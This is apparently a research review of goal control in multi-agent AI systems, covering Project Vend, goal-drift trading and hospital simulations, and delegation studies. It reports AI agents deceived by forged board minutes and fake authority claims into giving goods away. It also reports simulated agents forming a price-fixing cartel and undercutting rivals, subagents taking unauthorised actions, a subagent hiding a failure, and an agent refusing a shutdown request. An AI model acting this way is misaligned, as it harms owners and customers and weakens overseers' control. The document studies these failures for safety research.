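Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, found that agents did better without a coordinator than with one. In her centralised protocol, one agent reads the task and assigns roles to the others, who then work in parallel. In the sequential protocol, the agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads everything the earlier agents have produced, chooses its own role and may decide not to contribute.

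With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential protocol scored 0.875 and the coordinator scored 0.767, on a scale from 0.25 to 1. The sequential protocol's score was 14% higher, and with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5 it was about 12% higher. In a pilot with a weaker model, the sequential protocol scored 0.724 and the coordinator 0.640, but agents that all chose their roles at the same time scored 0.503. Many of them picked the same role because they couldn't see one another's choices.

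The sequential protocol has an information advantage because its later agents can read finished work, while the coordinator plans before any work is done and its agents don't see each other's results. Cursor's planners received reports from workers and set new tasks in response, which is a stronger kind of hierarchy than the one that did worse here. A fairer test would let the coordinator revise its assignments after seeing some results. The sequential protocol is slow, though, since the sixteenth agent has to wait for the other fifteen.

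Dochkina argues that only strong models benefit from organising themselves. When eight agents could choose their roles instead of taking fixed ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by 3.5% and GLM-5 got 9.6% worse. But GLM-5 gained from the sequential protocol, so a weaker model may need more information about what the other agents are doing.

She also removed a "hub" agent from groups of 32, and quality recovered within one iteration. This is weak evidence that a system would recover from losing its orchestrator, because every agent in the test was connected to every other, so no agent held a position that the rest depended on. The study has one author, uses artificial tasks and relies on language models to score the results.

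### One goal from start to finish

All of these experiments set a goal at the beginning and score the system against it at the end. Dochkina came closest to changing the goal during a run. Her planned disturbances include shifts in priorities, but she reports recovery results only for removed agents and replaced models.

The designs give some idea of what would happen if the council changed its mind halfway through. In the scaling study's centralised arrangement, each subagent takes up to three steps in a round before the orchestrator can give it new work. If the orchestrator passed the change on correctly, it could reach all three subagents at the start of the next round. The decentralised peers could learn of it in their next debate. The independent agents would carry on with the old goal, because nothing connects them to the user or to each other once they start.

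The mechanisms that catch errors might also hinder a correction to the goal. Suppose the clerk tells one peer that the council now wants visitor numbers instead of shop takings. That peer's work looks like a mistake to the other two, and a debate that aims for agreement could switch it back to takings. An orchestrator that hasn't been told about the change might discard the visitor numbers for the same reason. Agents that have learned to challenge the messages they receive would need some way to tell a bad instruction from a new one, such as checking with the clerk.

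A direct test would run the same tasks under each topology, change the goal partway through and count how many agents were still working towards the old goal one round later. It would also need to compare telling the orchestrator about the change with telling a single peer, because agents in the same topology may adopt a change from one agent but ignore it from another.

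## Project Vend, where an AI manager supervised an AI shopkeeper

Customers at the shops in Anthropic's Project Vend tried for months to change the system's goal while it was running, which nobody had tried in the earlier experiments. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, at first as a single agent called Claudius. Its standing instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, made it the owner of a vending machine and gave it the task of generating profits.

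Claudius lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and one employee got $200 from it by claiming it had already promised a discount, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which an AI "CEO" named Seymour Cash managed Claudius.

### Who decided what

Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel. In one message, Cash set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and added two rules: "All financial decisions require CEO approval. No pricing under 50% margin." If the margin is a share of the price, an item that cost the shop $2 had to sell for at least $4. Cash also made a subtraction error in the message, understating the revenue still needed by about $64.

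| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Sales targets and minimum margin | Cash |
| Finding suppliers and quoting prices | Claudius |
| Discounts, refunds and store credits | Claudius asked, Cash approved or refused |
| Designing and ordering branded clothing and gifts | Clothius, a third agent |
| Paying for stock | A person, after a request from Claudius |
| Replacing or shutting down an agent | Anthropic and Andon Labs |

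Cash had less to do than a full orchestrator. Customers mostly took their requests to Claudius, Cash's subordinate, so Cash often learned about new demands from it.

People controlled spending by not giving Claudius access to a payment interface. They loosened this control at a shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Claudius first needed human approval for orders there and could later spend up to $80 per purchase from a $1,000 budget, according to Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of the newspaper's account.

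### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

Refunds can cost more than the discounts they replace. Suppose every item sells for $10, and a shop grants 100 discounts of 20% and 10 full refunds. It gives up $200 + $100 = $300. If the number of discounts then falls by 80% and the number of refunds triples, it gives up $40 + $300 = $340. Anthropic published the changes in number but not the sums involved, so the real shop could have given up more or less money overall. It may also have been selling more, which would explain some of the extra refunds and make the fall in discounts more impressive.

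The shop became more profitable, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the CEO. Many other things changed during the same phase. Claudius moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It got new instructions, a system for tracking customers, a web browser and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. Andon Labs also split it into parallel branches that handled separate conversations, as its founders explain in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Reality*. The customers, Anthropic's staff, also grew tired of pressing for deals.

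Anthropic gives more credit to procedures. It told Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. The prices and waiting times Claudius quoted went up but became more realistic. Claudius could also now see what the shop had paid for each item in stock. These changes addressed bad prices before Claudius offered them, whereas Cash could refuse a discount only when Claudius asked for one.

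According to the website Learning Library's summary of Anthropic's video about the project, the manager helped turn a failing shop into a modestly profitable one. The written report is less favorable to the manager, and it is the better guide because it covers the refunds and approvals.

### A manager with the same weaknesses

Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Axel Backlund, one of Andon's founders, told Latent Space that Cash tended to start out strict about margins. Claudius would reply that a particular customer was in a difficult situation, and Cash would agree to make an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two held the same view.

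Profit remained the stated goal throughout, but the shop often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. This happened because Cash approved lenient treatment case by case, and each approval could look reasonable. Claudius also described the customers in ways that gave Cash little reason to disagree.

Lukas Petersson, the other founder, suspects that the agents reverted to their trained behaviour. Andon had written Cash's instructions to make it as capitalistic as possible, but developers train these models to be helpful assistants. Petersson thinks the agents reverted when hours of conversation filled their contexts with each other's messages instead of news from outside. His hypothesis fits the evidence fairly well, since the agents' shared weights inclined them to generosity despite instructions to pursue profit.

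The longest conversations drifted away from the shop altogether. Staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had been talking all night. In one exchange, after 12 hours and 47 minutes, Cash declared "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and claimed $527 plus an infinite pipeline of business across four continents. Claudius called this the ultimate recognition. Cash was responsible for keeping Claudius on task but was taking part in the conversation itself, and the hierarchy had no other agent to interrupt them. More forceful prompts eventually stopped most of the rambling, which suggests that instructions still influenced the agents somewhat.

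Another kind of failure came from a gap in both agents' knowledge. An engineer asked to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which one side would pay the other the difference if the market price changed. At a market price of $0.80, the shop would have owed the engineer $60. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee pointed this out.

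That employee had no position in the shop's hierarchy but exercised the independent judgement the CEO was meant to provide. Cash had the authority to refuse the contract, but it was no better than Claudius at recognising why it should. A supervising agent with a veto doesn't necessarily have different information or dispositions from the agent it supervises, and identical agents can make the same mistake, as Anthropic's peer agents did when 18 of them chose the same branch name.

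### Persuading the agents that the boss had changed

Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal described the newsroom shop in an article that To Vima reprinted. For the first week, the shop had no CEO and ran on Sonnet 3.7. Nearly 70 journalists could message Claudius, and one convinced it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Another cited a fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging for goods, and Claudius cut every price to zero.

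Anthropic then brought in a version with Sonnet 4.5 and Cash as CEO. Cash ended the free offer, and for a while Claudius turned down requests for lower prices. Then Katherine Long, the reporter behind the Soviet story, showed Claudius a forged document describing the shop as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. She added fake minutes of a board meeting in which the directors suspended Cash's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash, which discussed the news with Claudius and accepted it, and everything became free again.

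A refund is an exception that leaves the profit goal in place, but the forged minutes replaced that goal and removed Cash, the manager that enforced it. The claim reached Cash at the top of the hierarchy through its subordinate, the shopkeeper, which relayed it as news. Cash discussed it with the shopkeeper before giving way.

The comparison between the two versions is weak because there was only one shop, and Anthropic changed the model and added the manager at the same time. The second version resisted for a while, but both ended up charging nothing after someone made a false claim about whom or what the shop had to obey.

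Anthropic and Andon suggested that Claudius's context had filled up, making it easier for the agent to lose track of goals and guardrails. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the test, also said the model had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude. Both could have contributed, but even an agent with an empty context would have needed a way to check whether the board existed, and it couldn't do that from a document in the chat.

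Something similar had happened earlier at Anthropic, when Claudius ran a staff vote to choose Cash's name. One employee suggested a name and claimed that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had agreed that every Apple employee backed it, and Claudius credited it with 164,000 votes. Another participant persuaded Claudius that the vote was for the job itself, and a human became CEO. Petersson recalls that the winner resigned the next day, while Anthropic writes that the project's overseers had to take back control. Claudius had been left to decide who its superior was, so anyone who could persuade it could take over the top of the hierarchy.

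An agent that rejected every claim of new authority would be safer against impostors, but its real owners might struggle to correct it. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tested Vendo, a later Andon agent. Vendo rejected a fake letter on hotel letterhead that claimed official approval for a request. It also refused when a member of Fortune's staff asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. The refusal was correct if that person had no right to shut Vendo down, but refusing the same request from Andon Labs would be a failure of goal control.

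The owners therefore need a way to stop the agents without having to convince them. Andon Labs had one at the Journal and ended the experiment by shutting Claudius off.

### A different model, a narrower job or a fixed rule

A CEO running on a different model might have been harder to win over. Neither Anthropic nor Andon has reported trying this with Cash, so the evidence comes from later versions, in which the model improved but other things changed too. Backlund told Latent Space that with the latest Sonnet model, Claudius is better at avoiding prices that are too low and needs less restraint from Cash. This is stronger evidence that the shopkeeper improved than that the manager did.

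Newer models also have different faults. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 in a simulated vending business, and organised a price-fixing cartel when it competed with other agents. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a later simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for a drink and then undercut them at $2.14. The agents could email reports to a "management" address, but they received only acknowledgements and no one intervened. These were simulations in which the aim was to make the most money, so they don't show how the models would treat office staff. They do suggest that two ruthless agents could miss the same problems as easily as two lenient ones,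 so a different model is useful as a manager only if its weaknesses differ from the shopkeeper's.

The evidence for narrower jobs is a little more direct. Anthropic considered Clothius a more successful addition than Cash and thinks the clear division of roles helped, by letting Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Clothius also had other advantages, including its own design tools and a laser machine that Andon bought to etch tungsten cubes. Cash has since taken on a narrower job too, running new projects such as a mystery box while Claudius handles everyday requests.

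Clear roles haven't solved every problem. Backlund saw Cash tell Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until it had finished. Cash complained that this was the third time and said they would have to discuss Claudius's job. The instruction failed because it reached Claudius too late, not because Claudius disputed Cash's authority. The same problem affects corrections sent to subagents in the middle of a task.

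Fixed rules would be the most effective defense against the forged minutes. Cash's 50% margin existed only as text in a chat, so the agents could persuade themselves to drop it. If the checkout software had refused any price below twice the cost, the agents could not have cut the Journal's snack prices below that level, whatever they believed about the board. Refunds and credits would have needed separate limits. Neither company reports testing such a rule, although the lack of payment access in the office shops worked on the same principle.

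A rule is much weaker when an agent has to remember it. Luna, the AI agent that runs a San Francisco shop called Andon Market, wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, someone had to tell Luna to look up the policy before it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The shop's staff are officially Andon's employees, as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports, so Andon had kept some control over the consequences.

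Fixed rules also slow down legitimate changes. If the Journal had really wanted to give away snacks for a day, someone would have had to change the checkout software first. That delay seems reasonable for a shop whose customers fabricated board resolutions.

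## Trading simulations of goal drift between agents

Anthropic's shop was a single case of goal drift, but researchers can use a simulation to put many agents under the same pressures and measure how far each one drifts from its goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation built around a fictional investment fund called Apex Capital.

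### A fund that can't serve both goals

The agent manages the fund's portfolio. Its system prompt gives it one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. In each simulated quarter it receives a budget, share prices and news, then buys and sells shares. The researchers divided the shares into two groups, one suited to each goal, so every purchase advances one goal and hinders the other. This let them measure drift from the agent's trades instead of asking it what it was trying to do.

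News stories and emails push the agent towards the other goal. An agent with the emissions goal might read that competitors are earning more, but no message tells it to change its goal. While designing the messages, the researchers found that suggesting the agent could help someone by deviating from its goal worked better than blunt demands.

The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each test. When the prompt only stated the profit goal, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 on a drift scale from 0 to 1. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore emissions nearly eliminated the drift.

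That instruction wasn't enough when the agent had to change goals. In the goal-switching test, an agent with the emissions goal first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a set size, and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some of which began with 64 quarters of profit-seeking. Across the models, drift came more from keeping shares bought under the earlier goal than from buying new ones of the wrong kind, so an agent could follow the new goal in its latest decisions without reversing its earlier ones.

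### Context length or copied behaviour

As a run gets longer, the agent's instructions are further back in its context and it sees more examples of its own earlier behaviour. To separate the two effects, Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit-seeking phase with one long message that repeated a single token. This left the instructions just as far back but gave the agent no behaviour to copy. The models drifted much less, except in Haiku's failure to sell old shares, so context length alone doesn't explain most of the drift.

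Next, the researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text. Agents that saw more of these replies drifted more, which the researchers took as a sign that agents copy whatever pattern fills their context. But an agent that copies nonsense can't use its trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without having moved towards profit. Most of the correlations with the models' original drift also weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call this result "only suggestive evidence". There is stronger evidence against context length as the cause of drift than for pattern-matching.

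In another test, models continued from each other's records. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to buy some of the wrong shares when it took over from GPT-4o mini, while GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Sonnet. Few of these differences were statistically significant, but they raised the possibility that one agent could pass its drift to another.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

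In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) made such takeovers their main experiment. They used GPT-4o mini as the weak predecessor and tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the Gemini and Claude models both with and without extended reasoning. The trading experiments used 10 random seeds, which varied the shares on offer and the messages pressing the agent to deviate.

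Their drift score compares the money in shares that fit the goal with the money in shares that don't:

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total

If an agent has 70 out of 100 in aligned shares and 30 in misaligned ones, its score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.3. When the agent has invested everything, the score is the fraction of its money in misaligned shares. Idle cash counts as halfway between the two goals, so an agent with 40 in aligned shares and 60 in cash also scores 0.3. The score describes only the current portfolio, so an agent that has drifted can return to zero by selling its misaligned shares and putting all its money into aligned ones.

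When run on their own with the goal of maximising profits, all the newer models showed zero or near-zero goal drift through 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had them continue for 10 more quarters from the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted towards low emissions. The goal in their system prompt was still to maximise profits.

Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini adopted the drift and generally moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Testing Qwen only on its own would have missed this weakness, so an agent that will take over others' work needs testing with flawed records as well as clean ones.

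Unclear instructions caused some of the drift. The prompt in these tests told agents to reconsider old investments as well as new money. Without that instruction, GPT-5-mini struggled to return to the profit goal, though most of the other models changed little. All the takeovers used the same GPT-4o mini run, so the 10 seeds don't show how often other drifting records would have the same effect.

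Switching goals was harder for the agents. The agent had to cut emissions until the whole fund fell below 100 million tonnes a quarter, notice for itself when that happened, and then pursue profit as its final goal. GPT-4o mini acted as the agent during the emissions phase, which lasted either 16 or 32 quarters, and for 10 quarters after it. A newer model then took over for 10 more. GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift after both phase lengths, Gemini with reasoning did so only after the 16-quarter phase, and no other newer model did so after either.

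Most of the others knew that profit was now the goal. They put new money into profitable shares but kept the low-emission shares they had inherited. In a run of its own, Qwen similarly kept two poor performers it had identified as prime candidates for sale, because it had "no explicit sell orders". In the council's case, an agent told to switch to visitor numbers might start collecting them but leave the pages on shop takings in the draft.

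### A hospital queue

To test whether the results held in another setting, Menon and colleagues put agents in charge of an emergency-room queue. The agents' goal was to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill the patients were, while messages about deaths and bad publicity pushed the agents to put the sickest first. The drift score is the share of insured-uninsured pairs that are in the wrong order. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four pairs. If one uninsured patient is at the front of the queue and the other is at the back, two of the four pairs are wrong and the score is 0.5.

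Most models recovered much better in the hospital test than in the trading test. When they took over after a run of ordinary pressure, only Qwen still showed notable drift, and after a goal switch only Qwen and Gemini without reasoning failed to recover fully. But Gemini without reasoning and Claude with reasoning drifted in the hospital test even on their own, which they hadn't done in the trading test.

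The researchers think the results differ mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than running a portfolio. The switch was also easier to notice, because the prompt said what hour it would happen and the agent could see the time. The hospital test used only five seeds, so it is better evidence that inherited drift depends on the setting than of how common it is.

### Changing the goal of an agent already at work

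The goal-reversal test is the most directly relevant to revising goals. Each model spent 15 quarters maximising profits. The researchers then rewrote its original system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change, and ran 10 more quarters. They counted a model as having switched goals if its average drift from the profit goal exceeded 0.8.

Qwen and Claude without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched goals immediately, and Claude with reasoning was also good at switching. In one run, Claude with reasoning wrote, "OH NO! I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" It mistook its earlier trades for errors, although they had been correct when it made them.

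The new instruction was in the model's context, unlike an edited CLAUDE.md file that a running session hasn't reread, but some models still didn't follow it. The test was demanding, though, because nobody told the agents that their instructions had changed, and outside messages then urged them to pursue profit. Those messages may have caused some of the failures that the agents' own records seem to explain.

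In a separate test, the system prompt set the profit goal and a user message straight afterwards told the agent to minimise emissions. The two tests together show which changes each model accepted:

| Model | Unannounced reversal of the system prompt | User message contradicting the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Switched | Kept to the system prompt in every run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both versions | Switched | Consistently followed the user |
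| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning | Kept the old goal | Consistently followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Usually switched | Kept to the system prompt more often than the other version |
| Qwen3-235B | Kept the old goal | Kept to the system prompt more than any model except the two GPTs |

For Claude without reasoning, a plain message might therefore work where a silent edit fails. But the user sent the message before the agent had made any trades, so the test doesn't show that it would work after 15 quarters of pursuing another goal. A model that accepts a new goal from any user is also easy for the wrong person to redirect, as the journalists with the forged board minutes showed.

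### Resisting drift and accepting correction

Menon and colleagues warn that resistance to drift could itself become dangerous. An agent that deceives people has to keep its hidden aim for a long time, which is hard for today's agents because they tend to lose track of goals. An agent that pursues its goals more steadily might also resist people's attempts to correct it.

GPT-5.1 resisted inherited drift better than any other model tested, and it also adopted the reversed goal. This is some evidence that resisting drift doesn't have to conflict with accepting a revised goal. One explanation is that GPT-5.1 gives the system prompt more authority than anything that comes later. If so, control over its goals depends mostly on who can edit the system prompt, and a user who can only send messages cannot correct it.

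But GPT-5.1 was only switching from one assigned goal to another. The more serious worry is goals that a model learns in training, which a new prompt wouldn't remove. Neither study tested those. A model could follow every change of prompt in a trading game and still resist a change that threatened a goal it learned in training.

Testers also have no standard criterion for what counts as drift, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes. An agent that sensibly reorders its priorities after receiving new intelligence can act the same way as one that is drifting because it misread its orders. The trading score avoids this problem because the researchers know which goal is correct in each quarter. But it doesn't measure harm, so in the hospital, an agent that put a dying uninsured patient first would have scored as drifting.

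### What a short message leaves out

In the takeover tests, the successor reads the whole transcript of its predecessor's work, much as a Claude Code fork does. An ordinary subagent gets only a short delegation message, so the greater risk is that the message leaves out limits the user set.

In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on real delegation trees. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions for later approval. For instance, an agent asked to draft a referral letter also had a tool that could fax it. Nobody attacked the agents or tried to mislead them.

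On average across five models, trees of supervisors and workers completed 97.1% of the tasks and took an unauthorised action in 11.7%. Peer networks completed 86.1% and took an unauthorised action in 0.7%, close to the 0.4% for a single agent. The rate of unauthorised actions was 2.7% in trees with one level of delegation and 19.8% in trees with three. Networks of eight peers were about as safe as networks of two, so the increase wasn't caused by having more agents.

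The researchers attribute the difference to supervisors restating the user's request before it reaches the workers, but their figures only partly support this. In three-level trees running Gemini 3.1 Pro, agents took unauthorised actions in 23.0% of tasks, but a model that judged the transcripts found the user's limit weakened or missing in only 1.0%. Three of the other four models showed the same pattern. When the researchers checked the judge against human labels, it had missed about one in six cases of a weakened or missing limit, which is far too few to explain the gap. Many workers apparently received the limit intact and overstepped it anyway.

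GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem. As supervisor it often failed to pass on the limit, but Sol workers rarely acted on the omission, so all-Sol trees took unauthorised actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When Sol supervised workers running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate rose to 24.9%. Nano workers with a Nano supervisor overstepped in about 9% of tasks, so the stronger supervisor made them less safe. Developers have a financial reason to pair an expensive supervisor with cheap workers.

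Some kinds of information are more likely to be lost than others. In the office workflows of *EAIR* (2026), 93.8% of the first summaries omitted a manager's expression of uncertainty, while the rate of changes to the task's scope stayed between 0 and 3.3% at each hand-off. If a manager writes that an approval has probably come through, the word "probably" can easily be lost, and the approval is then reported as certain.

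In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a requirement can also lose its force without disappearing. One hand-off still mentioned a missing security approval but called it a formality, and the next agent asked to send the document. When a model compressed the record through several stages, all simulated in one response rather than by a real chain of agents, 97.2% of the hand-offs no longer treated the missing approval as a reason to stop. In a separate test on 64 damaged hand-offs, restoring the full requirement cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 0.

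Information can also get lost on its way up to the orchestrator. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a subagent couldn't open a page on the World Bank's website and didn't report the failure, so the orchestrator had no reason to revise its plan and kept sending the subagent requests that failed for the same reason.

### Sixty-four workers and one constraint

A simple model shows how such losses can add up. Suppose each hand-off keeps a constraint with probability 0.95, whatever happens at the others, and that an agent that never receives the constraint can't pass it on. The probability that the constraint survives *k* hand-offs is then:

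*P* = 0.95ᵏ

The council could reach 64 workers in several ways:

| Arrangement | Hand-offs before the last worker | Chance that the last worker gets the constraint | Average number of the 64 that get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star with one orchestrator | 1 | 0.95 | 60.8 |
| Three-level tree, each agent delegating to four | 3 | 0.857 | 54.9 |
| Chain of 64 workers | 64 | about 0.04 | 18.3 |

If the council corrects the goal and the tree relays the correction just as reliably, about nine of the 64 workers will keep pursuing the old goal.

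A star can fail in different ways that produce the same average number of correct workers. Suppose the orchestrator understands the request and writes 64 separate messages, each with a 5% chance of omitting the constraint. On average, 3.2 workers will miss the constraint and 60.8 will be correct, and the chance that all 64 miss it is effectively zero. Now suppose the orchestrator has a 5% chance of misreading the request, but copies its understanding perfectly into every message. The average is still 60.8 correct workers, but the workers are either all right or all wrong.

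Whether separate errors or a shared misreading is worse depends on the constraint. If the workers are collecting figures for towns of under 50,000 people, three bad results are easy to discard, and comparison with the other 61 helps to expose them. A shared misreading is much worse here because the workers' results all agree, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. But if the constraint is that nobody may contact the shops, a single contact breaks it, so separate errors are worse. They leave at least one worker without that instruction about 96% of the time, compared with 5% for a shared misreading.

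Real hand-offs aren't equally reliable, though. Xu and colleagues found that 71.9% of the losses along a path in their three-level trees happened at the first hand-off, compared with the roughly 35% expected if each of the three hand-offs had a 5% loss. Real trees are therefore more like the case where the orchestrator misreads the request, because a constraint lost at the top is missing for every agent below. Checking the first delegation messages would catch most of the losses.

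The figure of 0.95 is an assumption, but at least one measurement is fairly close. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) had an orchestrator give instructions to a coding subagent that could see only what the orchestrator wrote to it. In 29 of 292 attempts (9.9%) to build a piece of software, the orchestrator had a necessary detail but didn't pass it on in time. That rate is a lower bound for a whole build, which could involve several calls to the subagent, so it doesn't give the loss at a single hand-off.

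A system can avoid compounding losses by checking each action against the user's original request. Xu and colleagues tested a defence in which a separate agent read the request, set a rule for every tool, and kept those rules outside the delegation tree. Software then checked each tool call against the rules. This reduced unauthorised actions with every set of models, but lowered the task completion rate by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Some breaches remained, and the test automatically approved every request for user confirmation, whereas a real user might have refused.

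In the other defence, each agent passed its permissions to the next and could narrow but not widen them. This stopped every unauthorised action but also blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls the work required. Agents near the top couldn't predict what the workers would need, so they removed too many permissions.

### A steering agent that watches for drift

In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) also place the original goal outside the agents doing the work, but use it to correct unproductive work as well as wrong actions. Their steering agent sees the goal and what has happened so far. A check that takes about 0.3 seconds, and requires only a yes-or-no judgement from the model, estimates how much intervening at that moment could change the outcome. If the estimate is high enough, the steering agent usually goes on to reason for about 30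 seconds and write guidance.

They train the steering agent by trying interventions at points taken from earlier runs:

1. At each point, the steering agent proposes four interventions.
2. The working agent finishes the task twice after each intervention and twice without any.
3. The average change in score, whether up or down, trains the quick check to recognise moments that matter.
4. The differences between the interventions train the slower step to write guidance that helps.

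Only the steering agent learns from this. The agents doing the work stay the same, so a developer can add supervision without retraining them.

Shen and colleagues define drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall one, whereas drift at Apex Capital means moving towards a rival goal. By their definition, a search agent that has found the actress it needs but keeps looking up her film is drifting, although nobody has pushed it towards another goal. The researchers measure F1, the word overlap between the system's final answer and the correct one, rather than drift itself, so their results show better answers but don't establish how much of the improvement came from less drift.

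On seven sets of questions, the trained steering agent raised a single search agent's average F1 by 6.66 points, from 42.70 to 49.36 out of 100, while intervening slightly less than once per question. An untrained steering agent raised it by 1.84 points. The steering agent ran on a newer and stronger model than the search agent, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. But training the same model to write a plan at the start raised the score by only about 3 points, and training it to check the final answer raised it by about 2, so intervening during the work seems to have helped.

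Supervising several agents was harder. The researchers built a system with a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summariser. The steering agent saw only the hand-offs between them, and it could let each one through, add a note or send it back to be redone.

| Steering agent | Intervening at about a quarter of agent turns | Intervening at every hand-off |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −1.04 points | −7.14 points |
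| Trained | +3.90 points | +5.34 points |

When the untrained steering agent intervened at every hand-off, the agents took an average of 24.1 turns per question instead of 9.2 and gave worse answers. A supervisor can therefore do harm even when it has the right goal and sees every hand-off. With the trained version, the agents took 11.9 turns and reached an average F1 of 47.83. Training helped mainly on questions that required several pieces of evidence, and the trained version still made the system worse on two of the three sets of simpler questions.

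The steering agent judges everything against the goal it received at the start, and Shen and colleagues didn't test what happens when a person changes that goal partway through. If the clerk told only the planner that the council now wanted visitor numbers, the steering agent might treat the new work as drift and send it back.

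## Naming games in which a minority changes a group's convention

If the council's clerk tells only one peer that the goal has changed, that peer has to persuade the others. Researchers have measured how many agents it takes to change a group's behaviour in naming games, where the agents have to agree on something much simpler than a goal. They meet in pairs and try to choose the same name for something. Over many meetings, one name may spread through the whole group and become its convention.

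In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of language models play this game. They then added agents that always used a different name, to see whether a minority could overturn the convention. *Science Advances* published the study in 2025.

### One meeting at a time

The standard group had 24 agents, all running the same model, with ten letters to choose from as names. Each meeting followed the same steps:

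1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent reads the rules, the letters in a random order and a record of its last five meetings. The record gives both players' choices and the points from each meeting.
3. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.

The prompt tells the agent to maximise its own points in a game with a single partner. It never mentions a group, so nothing rewards the agents for agreeing on one letter across the whole population.

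### A convention without a leader

Most early meetings fail because the agents have no history. In a simpler version with two letters, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 70B repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and changed it 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. A letter that gets slightly ahead by chance therefore matches more often, and more agents repeat it.

When agents chose from ten letters, groups running three of the four models agreed on one letter within about 15 population rounds, a unit of time that grows with group size. Groups running Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

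Chance doesn't fully explain which letter wins. The Llama 3.1 agents showed no clear preference on their first move, choosing M 50.8% of the time, yet all 40 groups settled on M. The bias appeared once the agents had some history. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Testing a single agent on its first move would not have revealed which letter the group would adopt.

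### How many committed agents it takes

For the next test, the researchers started each group with a settled convention, so every agent remembered only the agreed letter of the two. They then made some agents "committed", meaning they used the other letter at every meeting. The researchers considered the convention overturned when 95% of recent meetings ended in a match on the new letter.

| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed against the favoured letter | Needed against the other letter |
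|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

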